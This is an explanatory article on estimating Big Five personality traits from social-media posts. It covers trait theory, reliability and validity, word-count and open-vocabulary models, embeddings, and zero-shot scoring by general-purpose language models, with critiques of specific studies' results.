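# Inferring Big Five personality traits from social-media text: methods, reliability and ethical limits

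## What are the Big Five traits, and why might writing reveal them?

Text-based personality inference estimates a person's character traits from their writing. On social media, software usually takes in someone's posts and returns five numbers, one for each of the traits psychologists call the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each of these numbers is an *inferred score*. The older method is a questionnaire, and a score computed from a person's own answers is a *self-report*. Inferred scores appeal to researchers and marketers because the posts already exist and nobody has to fill in a form. For the same reason, the person who wrote the posts may never learn that they were scored.

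### The five traits

Each trait is a continuous scale, like height, and most people are near the middle. "An extravert" is shorthand for someone towards one end. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, popular in offices and online forums, instead sorts people into 16 types. Gjurković (2025) points out in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* that this sorting goes wrong mostly for people near the average, who are the majority.

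Most of the everyday acts in the table below come from *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008), which compared 375 undergraduates' questionnaire scores with what they reported doing. The rest paraphrase questionnaire items.

| Trait | What it covers | A high scorer tends to | A low scorer tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Breadth and originality of mental life | Learn things for the fun of it; try odd new layouts for a room | Prefer routine work; take little interest in art |
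| Conscientiousness | Control of impulses in the service of tasks and goals | Turn up early; check an essay twice for typing errors | Leave dirty dishes for days |
| Extraversion | An energetic approach to people and the world | Walk up to strangers at a party | Keep quiet when they disagree |
| Agreeableness | Warmth and cooperation, as against antagonism | Lend out books; console an upset friend | Find fault; start quarrels |
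| Neuroticism | Proneness to anxiety, sadness and tension | Get upset when someone is angry with them | Take it easy; stay calm under strain |

These are tendencies, so many conscientious people still leave dirty dishes in the sink. The traits are also very broad. One widely used questionnaire divides each into six narrower *facets*, so a cheerful homebody and a gloomy thrill-seeker can have the same extraversion score.

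### Where the five came from

Psychologists derived the five traits from dictionary words that describe people. According to the *lexical hypothesis*, people coin words for the differences between them that matter in daily life, so a language's words for character roughly catalogue those differences. In 1936, Allport and Odbert collected almost 18,000 terms from an unabridged English dictionary. Cattell started from the 4,500 that named traits and reduced them to 35 variables, largely because analysing a longer list was too expensive in the 1940s.

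Cattell then applied factor analysis. In this method, many people rate themselves, or someone they know, on every word, and the researcher computes how strongly the ratings for each pair of words are correlated. People who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing and energetic, but they are no more or less likely to call themselves organized. The researcher then looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that could account for these correlations. Cattell thought there were twelve, but when Tupes and Christal reanalysed eight samples in 1961, they found five, "and nothing more of any consequence".

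When Goldberg, who gave the Big Five their name, had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, the same five dimensions appeared, which suggests they were not just a product of Cattell's short list. Psychologists who worked with questionnaires found similar traits. Costa and McCrae had scales for neuroticism, extraversion and openness. In 1983 they noticed that these resembled three of the five, and they added scales for the other two.

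The evidence for exactly five traits is weaker outside English and related languages. John and colleagues report that the five replicate well in Germanic languages, but that the picture is more complicated in non-Western ones. Openness is the least consistent trait, resembling intellect in German and something closer to rebelliousness in Dutch. Two Italian teams started with the same set of words but found different factors. Reanalyses of several languages suggest a sixth trait, honesty-humility. The Big Five are best taken as a good working summary of how people describe one another, and software that estimates only these traits misses whatever the summary leaves out.

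### From answers to a score

The Big Five Inventory (BFI) consists of 44 short phrases, such as "Is talkative", which respondents rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Eight of them concern extraversion. Five of these are scored as answered, and the other three, such as "Tends to be quiet", are reverse-scored, so a 2 becomes a 4. If someone answers 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4 to the first five and 2, 2 and 4 to the other three, the reversed answers become 4, 4 and 2. The eight scores add up to 28, and the extraversion score is their mean, 3.5. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of more than 3,000 items, uses the same reversal but takes the sum instead of the mean.

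A score of 3.5 means little until one knows how other people score. A *percentile* gives the share of a comparison group that scores lower. If the group averages 3.3, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 0.8 and a bell-shaped distribution, then 3.5 falls at about the 60th percentile. In a group with the same spread but an average of 3.7, the same score falls at about the 40th, so the choice of group matters a good deal. *Open-Source Personality Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland* (Twomey and Johnson, 2022) provides free comparison tables based on 18,591 people, with separate tables for different age groups.

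### Correlation, reliability and validity

Nearly all the evidence on inferred scores consists of *correlations*. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. To calculate it, researchers convert each score into its distance from the average in standard deviations, multiply each person's two values, and average the products. An r of 0 means the scores have no straight-line relationship, and an r of 1 means that either score can be calculated exactly from the other.

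The W. W. Norton textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* illustrates r = .30 with 200 imaginary people. Of the 100 whom others judge to be high on a trait, 65 also judge themselves high, compared with 50 by chance. This slightly overstates the agreement, because people in the example are only high or low. If scores are continuous and bell-shaped, and are split at the middle, r = .30 gives about 60 in 100.

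*Reliability* is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated on the same person. When people took the BFI twice, three months apart, their scores correlated at .85 on average. Bleidorn and Hopwood (2019) note in *Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory* that reliability also limits how strongly a measure can correlate with others. In classical test theory, the highest correlation two measures can reach is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a questionnaire has a reliability of .85 and a computer program has a reliability of .60, their scores cannot be expected to correlate above about .71, even if both measure the same trait.

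*Convergent validity* is how strongly a measure correlates with another measure of the same trait. John and colleagues gave 829 students three different Big Five questionnaires, and scores for the same trait correlated at .75 on average. Correlations are lower between self-reports and *informant reports*, which are scores computed from the answers of a person who knows the subject. Self-reports on the BFI correlated at .55 with the combined ratings of three peers, ranging from .67 for extraversion to .47 for conscientiousness.

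*Discriminant validity* is how well a measure of one trait stays distinct from measures of the others, so lower correlations between different traits are better. In the student sample, different traits correlated at only .19 on average, ignoring sign. The average correlation between self-reports of one trait and peer ratings of another was .09. The gap between .09 and .55 means that peers were picking up something specific about each trait, not just passing on a general good or bad opinion.

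Studies of inferred scores usually take the self-report as the *criterion*, the measure to check against, so the main r they report measures convergent validity. Bleidorn and Hopwood argue that discriminant validity has received much less attention. They cite a study of Facebook "likes" in which liking the brand Hello Kitty counted as a sign of high openness, low conscientiousness, low agreeableness and high neuroticism. If many signs each count towards several traits, the five scores become harder to distinguish.

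### Why writing might carry trait information

The lexical hypothesis concerns the words people have for describing each other, so it does not establish whether posts reveal their writers' personalities. They might, because traits are patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour, and people write about what they think, feel and do. Some people describe themselves outright. Others mention a party or a deadline, or use phrasing that may reflect their traits. For instance, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, found that people high in neuroticism used the phrase "sick of" disproportionately often.

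The psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model* describes what happens when someone judges a thing they cannot see from cues that they can. On one side of the lens, the hidden trait correlates with various cues, some strongly and most of them weakly. On the other side, the cues correlate with the judgment, because the judge gives weight to them. Accuracy depends on how well the two sides match. In its simple form, which leaves out anything that a weighted sum of the cues would miss, the relation is

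accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here Rₑ is how well the best possible weighting of the cues predicts the trait, Rₛ is how consistently the judge applies their own weighting, and G is how closely the two weightings agree. If Rₑ is .5, Rₛ is .9 and G is .8, accuracy is .36. Software that applies fixed weights is perfectly consistent, which raises accuracy to .40. Giving the software the best possible weights would raise it to .50, the highest accuracy that any weighting of these cues can reach.

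David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model divides accurate personality judgment into four steps. The person must do something relevant to the trait, the evidence must be available to the judge, the judge must detect it, and the judge must use it correctly. A failure at any step undermines the later ones. An invented post can serve as an example: "Rewrote the shopping list in aisle order again. Tom says I need help. Tom also forgot the milk."

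- **Relevance.** Planning and organising belong to conscientiousness, so putting a list in aisle order is a relevant act, provided that conscientious people really do it more than others. The "again" is a complication. Repeated checking might come from anxiety, which would point to neuroticism.
- **Availability.** The author had to do it and then post it. The unpaid parking fine on the kitchen table never reached the timeline.
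- **Detection.** A program that counts words from a fixed list may register "help" and miss the orderliness, which no single word in the post conveys. A human reader or a language model can get it from the sentence.
- **Utilisation.** Someone who takes "I need help" literally will raise the neuroticism score because of a joke. Even a judge who gets the joke should let one shopping list move the conscientiousness score only a little.

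Seeing more of a person's behavior makes judgments of their personality somewhat more accurate. Blackman and Funder showed judges between 5 and 30 minutes of videotaped conversation. According to W. W. Norton, agreement with the subjects' self-descriptions rose from about .21 to .27 with longer viewing, while agreement among the judges barely changed, from .24 to .26. This is probably because early impressions rest on stereotypes the judges share. Two judges can therefore agree and both be wrong, and the same could plausibly be true of two computer programs.

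Some traits are also easier to see than others. Strangers agree much more readily about who is talkative than about who worries. Writing may narrow that gap, because a worry that doesn't show in person can appear in a post, but only if the writer chooses to share it.

### What is peculiar about social-media text

People write posts to sell a bicycle, congratulate a cousin or win an argument, so whatever the posts reveal about personality is a by-product, unlike answers to a questionnaire designed to measure traits. Many posts are only a sentence long. Messages between friends can be even shorter, and they rely on shared context that a program lacks.

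People also adapt their posts to their audience. Gjurković observes that people rarely discuss personal troubles on LinkedIn, whereas the anonymity of the discussion site Reddit makes sensitive subjects easier to raise. Psychologists distinguish "strong" situations, in which nearly everyone behaves alike, from "weak" ones, which leave room for individual differences and so reveal more about personality. By that reasoning, a Reddit thread should be better evidence than a job announcement on LinkedIn. Each platform also attracts different kinds of people, so a sample of its users is seldom representative of the public.

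Researchers have moved from one kind of text to the next as each became available. Pennebaker and King studied student writing in 1999, and a collection of 2,467 student essays with Big Five scores is still in use. Later studies used blogs, including one that covered 3,000 bloggers. On Facebook, an application called myPersonality offered psychological tests between 2007 and 2012, and nearly 7.5 million people took at least one. Schwartz and colleagues used 15.4 million messages from about 75,000 of its volunteers. Outside researchers lost access to the myPersonality data in 2018. Gjurković collected 17 million Reddit comments by more than 10,000 users, some of whom had posted their own test results. Earlier programs had to be trained on texts whose authors had taken a questionnaire, but a general-purpose language model can now return five scores for a stranger's posts without any scored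 examples.

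## How does a trained model turn posts into trait scores?

Researchers build a *trained model* using posts and personality questionnaire answers from the same people. Software converts each person's posts into a row of numbers, and a statistical procedure looks for the weights that best predict the questionnaire results from those numbers. Researchers can then apply these weights to anyone's posts, including those of people who never took the questionnaire. Models differ mostly in what the software counts in the posts.

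### Counting words in fixed categories

For a long time, psychologists counted words from lists that experts had drawn up beforehand, an approach now called *closed vocabulary*. The most widely used program of this kind is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Its 2007 version has 64 categories, some grammatical, such as articles and prepositions, and others topical, such as family or the body ("nose", "hips", "gut"). The program counts how many of a person's words fall into each category and divides by that person's total word count. For example, if 240 of someone's 4,000 words are "I", "me" or "my", they score 6% on first-person singular pronouns.

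In *Linguistic styles*, Pennebaker and King (1999) asked whether word use was consistent enough to count as a personal characteristic. Their samples included diaries by 15 inpatients with substance abuse problems, writing assignments by 35 students and journal abstracts by 40 social psychologists. Word use was fairly stable and modestly linked to the Big Five. People high in neuroticism used "I" and negative emotion words more, and extraverts used more positive emotion words.

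The links between word use and personality traits have stayed modest. Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2022), in *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, pooled data on 52 LIWC categories from 31 samples with 85,724 people. They analysed correlations between word use and people's self-reports separately from correlations between word use and observers' ratings. The table shows the strongest category for each trait, with correlations that the researchers adjusted upwards to allow for the unreliability of the personality measures.

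| Trait | Strongest category, self-reports | Correlation | Strongest category, observers' ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Words of more than six letters | .11 | Total number of words | .18 |
| Conscientiousness | Negative emotion | -.12 | Swearing | -.35 |
| Extraversion | Social words | .08 | Total number of words | .31 |
| Agreeableness | Anger | -.14 | Swearing | -.39 |
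| Neuroticism | Negative emotion | .12 | "I", "me", "my" | .29 |

Together, the categories explained 5.1% of the variation in self-reports (equivalent to a correlation of about .23) and 38.5% of the variation in observers' ratings (about .62).

In terms of Brunswik's lens, the self-report columns show how well each cue tracks the trait, and the observer columns show how heavily observers rely on it. Observers are often right about the direction of a cue but wrong about its size. People who swear a lot describe themselves as slightly less agreeable (-.10), but the correlation with observers' ratings is about four times as strong. Other cues mislead observers altogether. Observers rated wordy people as more extraverted (.31), although word count was almost unrelated to self-reported extraversion (.03). The mistake is understandable, because extraverts did use more words in spoken samples (.23).

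Only 20 of the 260 possible pairings of a trait with a word category held for both self-reports and observers. These are the "kernel of truth" in the paper's title. The categories paired with neuroticism include "I", anxiety words, sadness words and negations such as "not".

The gap between 5.1% and 38.5% needs careful interpretation. Raters who have little except someone's words must base their ratings on them, whereas people answering a questionnaire can draw on their whole lives. The observer figures also come from only five samples with 1,637 people, against 25 samples and about 84,000 people for self-reports. The range of uncertainty for swearing and agreeableness runs from -.71 to -.07. Still, the contrast matters when software is checked against human readers, because its scores could match their impressions closely but be a poor guide to how the writers see themselves.

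The correlation between word use and personality also depends on how formal the language is. Angry words correlated with conscientiousness at -.15 in informal language, such as social media, but only at -.05 in more formal language. When Koutsoumpis and colleagues ran their own manuscript through LIWC, a third of its words had more than six letters. That would suggest very open-minded authors, but long words are common in journal articles.

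### Letting the posts supply the vocabulary

A fixed word list misses anything its compilers left out. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of "hug", whose use correlated with agreeableness in Yarkoni's 2010 study of 406 bloggers. LIWC had no category for physical affection, so a category count would have missed it. Lists also misclassify words in new settings. "Crude" may be a negative word in a student essay, but in an energy report it usually describes oil.

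*Open vocabulary* methods start from the words, phrases and symbols people use. They need very large samples because most words are rare and thousands of comparisons produce many chance correlations. Yarkoni's bloggers wrote an average of about 115,000 words each, yet only 13 single words were reliably related to conscientiousness. Schwartz and colleagues, with about 75,000 Facebook volunteers, found thousands. They showed the effect of sample size by looking for words that distinguish men from women in random subsets of their data. They found none with 50 people, seven with 500, and 13,152 with 50,000.

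Each volunteer had written at least 1,000 words, and the average was 4,129, spread over 206 status updates. After adjusting for age and gender, the researchers found that these expressions, among others, set people apart:

- **Extraversion:** "party", "love you" and "ladies" at the high end; "computer", "reading" and "anime" at the low end.
- **Neuroticism:** "hate" and "depressed" at the high end; "blessed", "beach", "team" and "church" at the low end.
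- **Openness:** "art", "universe" and "soul" at the high end; "2day" and "ur" at the low end.

A psychologist could have guessed some of these correlations, but nobody had previously linked introversion to words about Japanese cartoons. Emotionally stable users' mentions of the beach and sports teams suggest that an active life may be related to emotional stability, though the correlations don't show which causes which.

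Schwartz and colleagues compared the two approaches by training models on three quarters of the volunteers and testing them on the rest. Predictions from LIWC categories correlated with self-reports at .21 to .29, and predictions from open-vocabulary features at .31 to .42. Adding LIWC to the open-vocabulary features did not improve the predictions, so those features already contained the predictive information in the LIWC categories.

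The same words predicted gender and age far more accurately than personality. Predictions of gender were correct for 91.9% of people, and predictions of age had a correlation of .84 with actual age. Gjurković found the same ranking on Reddit, where models predicted gender with over 90% accuracy and reached correlations of up to .7 for age, but only .2 to .4 for the Big Five. This makes any trait model harder to interpret, because age and gender are related to personality. A model that can distinguish a teenager from a 40-year-old can already predict conscientiousness to some extent. Gjurković points out that it may then treat a young person's slang and short sentences as signs of low conscientiousness. Schwartz and colleagues controlled for age and gender when they listed the words associated with each trait, but not when they made predictions.

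### Building a model step by step

Several of the same researchers then turned this approach into something closer to a psychological test. In *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) studied 71,556 volunteers from the myPersonality Facebook application, each of whom had written at least 1,000 words in status updates. They set 4,824 people aside and built the model on the other 66,732. This separation is essential because a model with thousands of features can fit accidents of its training data that will not recur in new people, such as one very anxious person often mentioning Denver.

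The software first split each message into words. It also treated ":-)", "!!!" and "omg" as words, because a conventional program would discard them or break them up.

**Finding phrases.** "Happy birthday" means more than "happy" and "birthday" separately, while "in the" is just two common words that often meet. To tell them apart, Park and colleagues used *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often a phrase occurs with how often chance would produce it:

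PMI = log [ p(phrase) ÷ (p(first word) × p(second word) × …) ]

Here p is the share of the text that a word or phrase makes up. Suppose "happy" is one word in 1,000 and "birthday" one in 2,000. By chance, "happy birthday" would occur once in 2 million words. If it occurs once in 4,000 words, it is 500 times as common as chance predicts, and its PMI is the natural logarithm of 500, about 6.2. The cut-off was three times the number of words in the phrase, or 6 for a pair, so "happy birthday" is kept. If "in the" is five times as common as chance predicts, its PMI is about 1.6, so it is removed.

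The software divided the number of times each person used a word or phrase by that person's total word count. Park and colleagues kept the 24,530 words and phrases that at least 1% of people had used. They also recorded whether each person had ever used each one. For some expressions, a single use is informative and the exact frequency adds mostly noise.

**Grouping words into topics.** A method called *latent Dirichlet allocation* (LDA) treats every message as a mixture of topics and every topic as a set of words with different weights. It begins with a rough assignment of words to topics and refines it repeatedly, so that words found in the same messages end up together. One resulting topic contained "human", "spiritual", "compassion", "existence" and "universe". The procedure had no information about who wrote what, or about anyone's personality. The researchers set the number of topics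 at 2,000 and calculated each person's use of a topic as

p(topic | person) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person)

The researchers measured how much a person used a topic by multiplying each word's share of the person's writing by the probability that the word belonged to the topic, then adding up the results. If "spiritual" is 0.1% of someone's words and has a probability of .6, and "universe" is 0.2% and has a probability of .4, the two contribute 0.06% and 0.08%. Topics help with rare words, because someone who never writes "existence" may still use other words from the same topic.

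The frequencies, the yes-or-no values and the topics made 51,060 features for each person. For each trait, Park and colleagues first dropped the features that had little or no correlation with the self-reports. They then used *principal components analysis*, which replaces features that rise and fall together with a smaller number of combined scores. If people who write "party" also tend to write "tonight" and "drunk", one component can capture much of the variation in all three. This left 5,106 components, a tenth of the original number of features.

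**Fitting the weights.** The last step was *ridge regression*, a version of ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights. For each trait, it finds the weights b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ bⱼ²

Here yᵢ is person i's self-report, xᵢⱼ is that person's value on component j, and b₀ is a constant. The first part sums the squared prediction errors over everyone in the training set. The second part is the penalty, and λ sets how strong it is. When λ is zero, this is ordinary regression, and as λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero.

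The penalty matters most when features overlap. Suppose the same people use two words at almost the same rate. Weights of 5 and -4.6 predict nearly the same scores for them as weights of .2 and .2, because both pairs add up to .4. Ordinary regression may produce the first pair if it fits the training data slightly better, but its predictions will be badly wrong for a new person who uses only one of the words. The squares of the first pair add up to about 46 and those of the second to .08, so ridge regression gives the second pair. The fit to the training data is slightly worse, but the predictions are steadier.

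### A toy model with three words

In an example with invented numbers, a model scores extraversion from only three words. A new person's posts total 4,000 words. For each of the three words, the software calculates how many standard deviations the person's use is above or below the average.

| Word | Uses | Per 1,000 words | Average person | Standard deviation | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
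|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "party" | 8 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +1.5 | +.20 | +.30 |
| "computer" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 | -0.4 | -.15 | +.06 |
| "apparently" | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | +1.0 | -.10 | -.10 |

The contributions add up to .26, so the model puts this person about a quarter of a standard deviation above average, or near the 60th percentile. Mentioning computers less often than average raised the score a little. One extra "apparently" would have changed the result noticeably, so a real model needs many features and a lot of text.

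Real predictions also stay close to the average. If inferred scores correlate with self-reports at .42, the best predictions vary only .42 times as much as the self-reports do. For someone whose inferred score is two standard deviations above the average inferred score, the best prediction is therefore a self-report about .84 standard deviations above average.

The actual model is much harder to inspect than this one because each of its weights applies to a component that combines thousands of words and phrases. Park and colleagues call it a "black box". To get some idea of how it worked, they checked afterwards which expressions went with high and low predictions. "Stoked", "pumped" and "dinner with" went with high predicted extraversion, and "probably", "chemistry" and "i should" went with low.

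### Testing the scores on new people

For the 4,824 people held out from training, inferred scores correlated with self-reports at .38 on average. The table compares these results with those of Schwartz and colleagues, who used data from the same Facebook application.

| Trait | LIWC categories (Schwartz and colleagues) | Open vocabulary (Schwartz and colleagues) | Park and colleagues, everyone | Park and colleagues, people who took the 100-item questionnaire |
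|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .29 | .42 | .43 | .46 |
| Conscientiousness | .29 | .35 | .37 | .38 |
| Extraversion | .27 | .38 | .42 | .41 |
| Agreeableness | .25 | .31 | .35 | .40 |
| Neuroticism | .21 | .31 | .35 | .39 |

Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the questionnaire scores used as the criterion. Volunteers who had answered only 20 questions had noisier scores, and the average correlation among them was .34, compared with .41 among those who had answered 100. A 336-item questionnaire did not raise the correlation further.

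Park and colleagues also compared inferred trait scores with facets, the narrower traits within each of the five, in 348 people who had taken the longest questionnaire. Inferred neuroticism correlated at .37 with depression and .35 with anxiety, but only at .10 with immoderation, the tendency to give in to cravings. Inferred conscientiousness correlated at only .08 with cautiousness, so a low inferred score for conscientiousness is poor evidence that someone is reckless.

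The inferred scores for different traits overlapped more than the questionnaire scores did, with average absolute correlations of .29 and .19 respectively. Inferred conscientiousness and agreeableness correlated at .44, compared with .17 for the self-reports. This is probably because the two traits share vocabulary. Words like "great" and "wonderful" raise both scores, and swearing lowers both. Removing the shared words would make the scores more distinct but probably less accurate, so Park and colleagues kept them. The model therefore captures a general impression of niceness along with each trait, and a profile that shows someone as both kind and organised contains less separate information than it appears to.

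To test whether the scores were stable over time, the researchers divided the posts into four six-month periods and scored each period separately for people who had written at least 1,000 words in it. Scores from neighbouring periods correlated at about .70 on average, ranging from .62 for neuroticism to .76 for conscientiousness. The average correlation between the first and last periods was .61. Retest correlations for questionnaires are typically .65 to .85. These results show that the model does not respond only to passing moods, but they do not show that it measures personality, because a person's job, hobbies and vocabulary are also stable.

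For 745 people, a Facebook friend had also rated their personality. The inferred scores correlated with self-reports at .39 on average, and the friends' ratings at .32. This difference was not statistically significant (p = .12), and the friends had answered only two questions per trait. With proper questionnaires, people who know someone well usually reach .40 to .60, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The model did clearly better than the friends only on openness, at .46 against .25.

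The model's scores and the friends' ratings correlated at only .24, and averaging them raised agreement with self-reports to .45. Posts seem to contain information that a friend's two answers leave out, and vice versa.

If inferred extraversion measures extraversion, it should correlate with the same things as self-reported extraversion does. Park and colleagues compared inferred and self-reported scores for each of the five traits against 14 other measures, and the direction of the correlation matched in 60 of the 70 pairs. The inferred scores usually had weaker correlations. Extraversion correlated with life satisfaction at .24 by self-report and .13 by text, and openness correlated with liberal politics at .32 by self-report and .22 by text. These comparisons favour questionnaires, since most of the other measures were self-reports too. For the number of Facebook friends, which came from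 the profile, inferred extraversion had a slightly stronger correlation than self-reported extraversion (.23 against .18).

People who described themselves as conscientious had visited the doctor slightly less often (-.05), but those the model scored as conscientious had visited more often (.12). Age could explain this mismatch if the model gives higher conscientiousness scores partly for writing like an older adult.

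### From word counts to embeddings

All these models ignore word order beyond phrases of two or three words. They represent "I finally stopped worrying" and "I never stopped worrying" almost identically. A counting model also cannot link "shattered" with "worn out" unless both expressions occur often enough in the training data.

*Embeddings* address both problems. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings usually come from a *transformer*, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text before anyone uses it for personality. The network splits the text into words or fragments of words and gives each a starting list of numbers. It then repeatedly adjusts each list according to the surrounding words, so "sick" gets different numbers in "sick of this" and "home sick with flu". Finally, it combines these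 lists into one for the whole text. In the basic versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used models, that list has 768 numbers.

Researchers can get trait scores from a transformer such as BERT in two ways. The simpler way is to leave the transformer unchanged and train a small model on its embeddings, much as Park and colleagues trained theirs on word counts. The other is *fine-tuning*, in which researchers attach an output for the trait score to the transformer, feed it posts by people whose self-reports they know, and adjust its weights slightly after each error. Fine-tuning can pick up patterns that the general-purpose embeddings blurred, but the model can also memorise the training data more easily because BERT has 110 million weights to adjust.

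Both methods add outside knowledge of language, but neither increases the number of people with questionnaire scores. Park and colleagues trained on data from 66,732 such people, while the Reddit collection that many recent studies use has 1,568 with Big Five scores. To get around this shortage, Gjurković first trained models on the far larger group of Reddit users who had posted only a Myers-Briggs type. He then used people who had posted both a Myers-Briggs type and Big Five scores to convert the models' output into Big Five scores. These scores correlated with the Big Five scores of people left out of training.

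*Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (Maharjan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable recent results for embeddings. The researchers trained a neural network on embeddings of 935,102 Reddit posts from that collection, averaging 90 words, to predict whether a post's author was above or below the median on each trait. They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUROC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen post by a high scorer a higher value than one by a low scorer. Guessing gives .5 and a perfect model gives 1. Embeddings from an OpenAI model scored .82 or .83, those from RoBERTa .80 to .82, and those from BERT .73 to .75, compared with .63 to .66 for features from LIWC and several emotion dictionaries.

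These figures are probably too high. If trait scores follow a bell curve, an AUROC of .82 corresponds to a correlation of about .68. That would mean a single 90-word Reddit post reveals far more about personality than the 4,000 words of Facebook updates from which Park and colleagues obtained a correlation of .38. A correlation of .68 is also well above the .2 to .4 that Gjurković obtained on Reddit.

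The most likely explanation is how Maharjan and colleagues divided their data. They treated every post as a separate case, labelled it with its author's trait scores, and describe no step to keep each author's posts in the same set. With about 600 posts per author, a random split puts nearly every author in both the training set and the test set. A model can then predict trait scores correctly by recognising the author. If someone constantly writes about the same video game in the same style, the network can learn to associate such posts with low extraversion. It will then be right about that person's other posts without having learned anything about introverts. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on people who were not in the training data.

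Embeddings may well still beat word categories in a fairer test, since Schwartz and colleagues had already found that richer features beat LIWC on new people, but the size of the advantage is unknown. Another of Maharjan and colleagues' results looks odd. When they added all the dictionary features to the OpenAI embeddings, the AUROC fell from about .82 to about .64. Extra information should not reduce performance that much, so the fitting probably went wrong.

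Maharjan and colleagues also compared trained models with GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model that received instructions but no scored examples. With traits scored from 0 to 100, the model using OpenAI embeddings had an average squared error of 527, and GPT-4o had 766. They describe this as 45% lower error, but the reduction is 31%; GPT-4o's error was 45% higher than the trained model's. Any overlap between the people whose posts were used for training and testing would have helped only the trained model. The prompt also wrongly described the Reddit post given to GPT-4o as someone's answers to five questions.

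### Showing the evidence, and running the model backwards

Embeddings make a model's scores even harder to explain, because no single number in an embedding has a plain meaning. Gjurković's alternative, SIMPA, uses embeddings more narrowly, to search a person's posts for statements that resemble items from established questionnaires. If someone writes "I always end up hiding in the kitchen at parties", the software might match this to an item about keeping in the background and count it as evidence of low extraversion. It then adds up the matches for each facet and trait. Anyone who doubts a score can read the matched sentences and check whether any of them was a joke.

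SIMPA can also leave a trait unscored when a person's posts contain too little evidence about it. If the posts contain plenty of evidence about openness but almost none about neuroticism, it scores openness and leaves neuroticism blank. The models described above score all five traits for everyone, however thin the evidence. Gjurković reports that SIMPA's accuracy is competitive with that of conventional models.

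*PsychAdapter* (2026) adapts a language model to write as a person with given trait levels might, the reverse of estimating traits from text. Researchers can use its output as another way to see which patterns a model has learned from its training data. When trained on tweets and set to very high extraversion, it writes about parties, drinking and a wonderful boyfriend. At high conscientiousness, it writes about work and responsibilities whether it was trained on tweets or blogs, but it mentions the gym only when trained on tweets. At low agreeableness, it uses coarse language when trained on tweets but stays polite when trained on blogs. A scoring model that had learned from Twitter to associate rudeness with low agreeableness would therefore probably rate a disagreeable blogger as fairly agreeable.

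## Can a general-purpose language model score personality without training?

To make a *zero-shot* estimate, someone pastes a person's posts into a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, and asks for a score for each Big Five trait. This requires no posts paired with questionnaire scores, because the model is neither trained for the task nor given scored examples. Its training text almost certainly contained a lot about personality, though, from psychology textbooks to everyday complaints about other people.

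A general-purpose language model can score personality without training to some extent. On Facebook posts, zero-shot scores correlate with self-reports at about .3, somewhat lower than for the best trained models. On other kinds of text, correlations for single traits range from about zero to .64.

### From a prompt to a score

Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, ran the first large test on social-media posts. They drew 1,000 adults at random from the myPersonality volunteers who had completed a 100-item questionnaire and written at least 200 status updates. Their procedure had four steps:

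1. They took each person's latest 200 updates, which averaged 17 words, and split them into ten batches of 20, because the models could take in only a limited amount of text at once.
2. They sent each batch with a prompt that began "Rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions." The rest of it asked for a number from 1 to 5 for each trait and nothing else.
3. They made every request three times, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently.
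4. They averaged each trait over the batches and the repeats.

If someone's extraversion ratings from the ten batches were 4, 3, 3, 4, 2, 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3, the score would be their mean, 3.2. Averaging reduces errors that vary from batch to batch, such as those caused by two weeks of gloomy posts, but not errors that recur in every batch, such as taking a running joke literally.

Peters and Matz used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023. The table shows how their scores correlated with self-reports.

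| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .28 | .33 |
| Conscientiousness | .22 | .26 |
| Extraversion | .29 | .32 |
| Agreeableness | .30 | .32 |
| Neuroticism | .26 | .29 |
| Average | .27 | .31 |

GPT-4 did better on every trait, but the difference was not statistically significant for any single trait. Park and colleagues' trained model reached .41 among users of the same application who had taken the same 100-item questionnaire.

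Twenty updates, about 340 words, gave the models a substantial share of the accuracy they reached with all 200, and most correlations were close to their maximum well before 200. The posts date from 2007 to 2012, and Peters and Matz expect better results on current posts because the models' training text is mostly newer.

### Rankings and levels

Correlations do not show whether scores are too high or too low overall, and many of these scores were. Both models rated people as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than they rated themselves. GPT-4 also overestimated extraversion, while GPT-3.5 underestimated it. A rating of "4 out of 5 for neuroticism" therefore means little unless we know what score the model gives an average person.

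The models' errors in trait levels also differed between men and women. On the questionnaire, women scored higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism. The models' ratings greatly exaggerated the difference in agreeableness and showed no significant difference in neuroticism. They also put women higher on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, which the questionnaire did not.

Peters and Matz conclude that the inferences are less accurate for men, and possibly for older adults. Errors in the predicted scores were larger for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and GPT-3.5 (but not GPT-4) made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness. However, the correlations within each group, which reflect how well the models rank people, did not differ significantly between men and women or between younger and older users. A model that rates every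 man half a point too low on agreeableness, for example, still keeps the men in the same order. The older users were the upper half of a sample with an average age of 24, so the study provides little evidence about pensioners.

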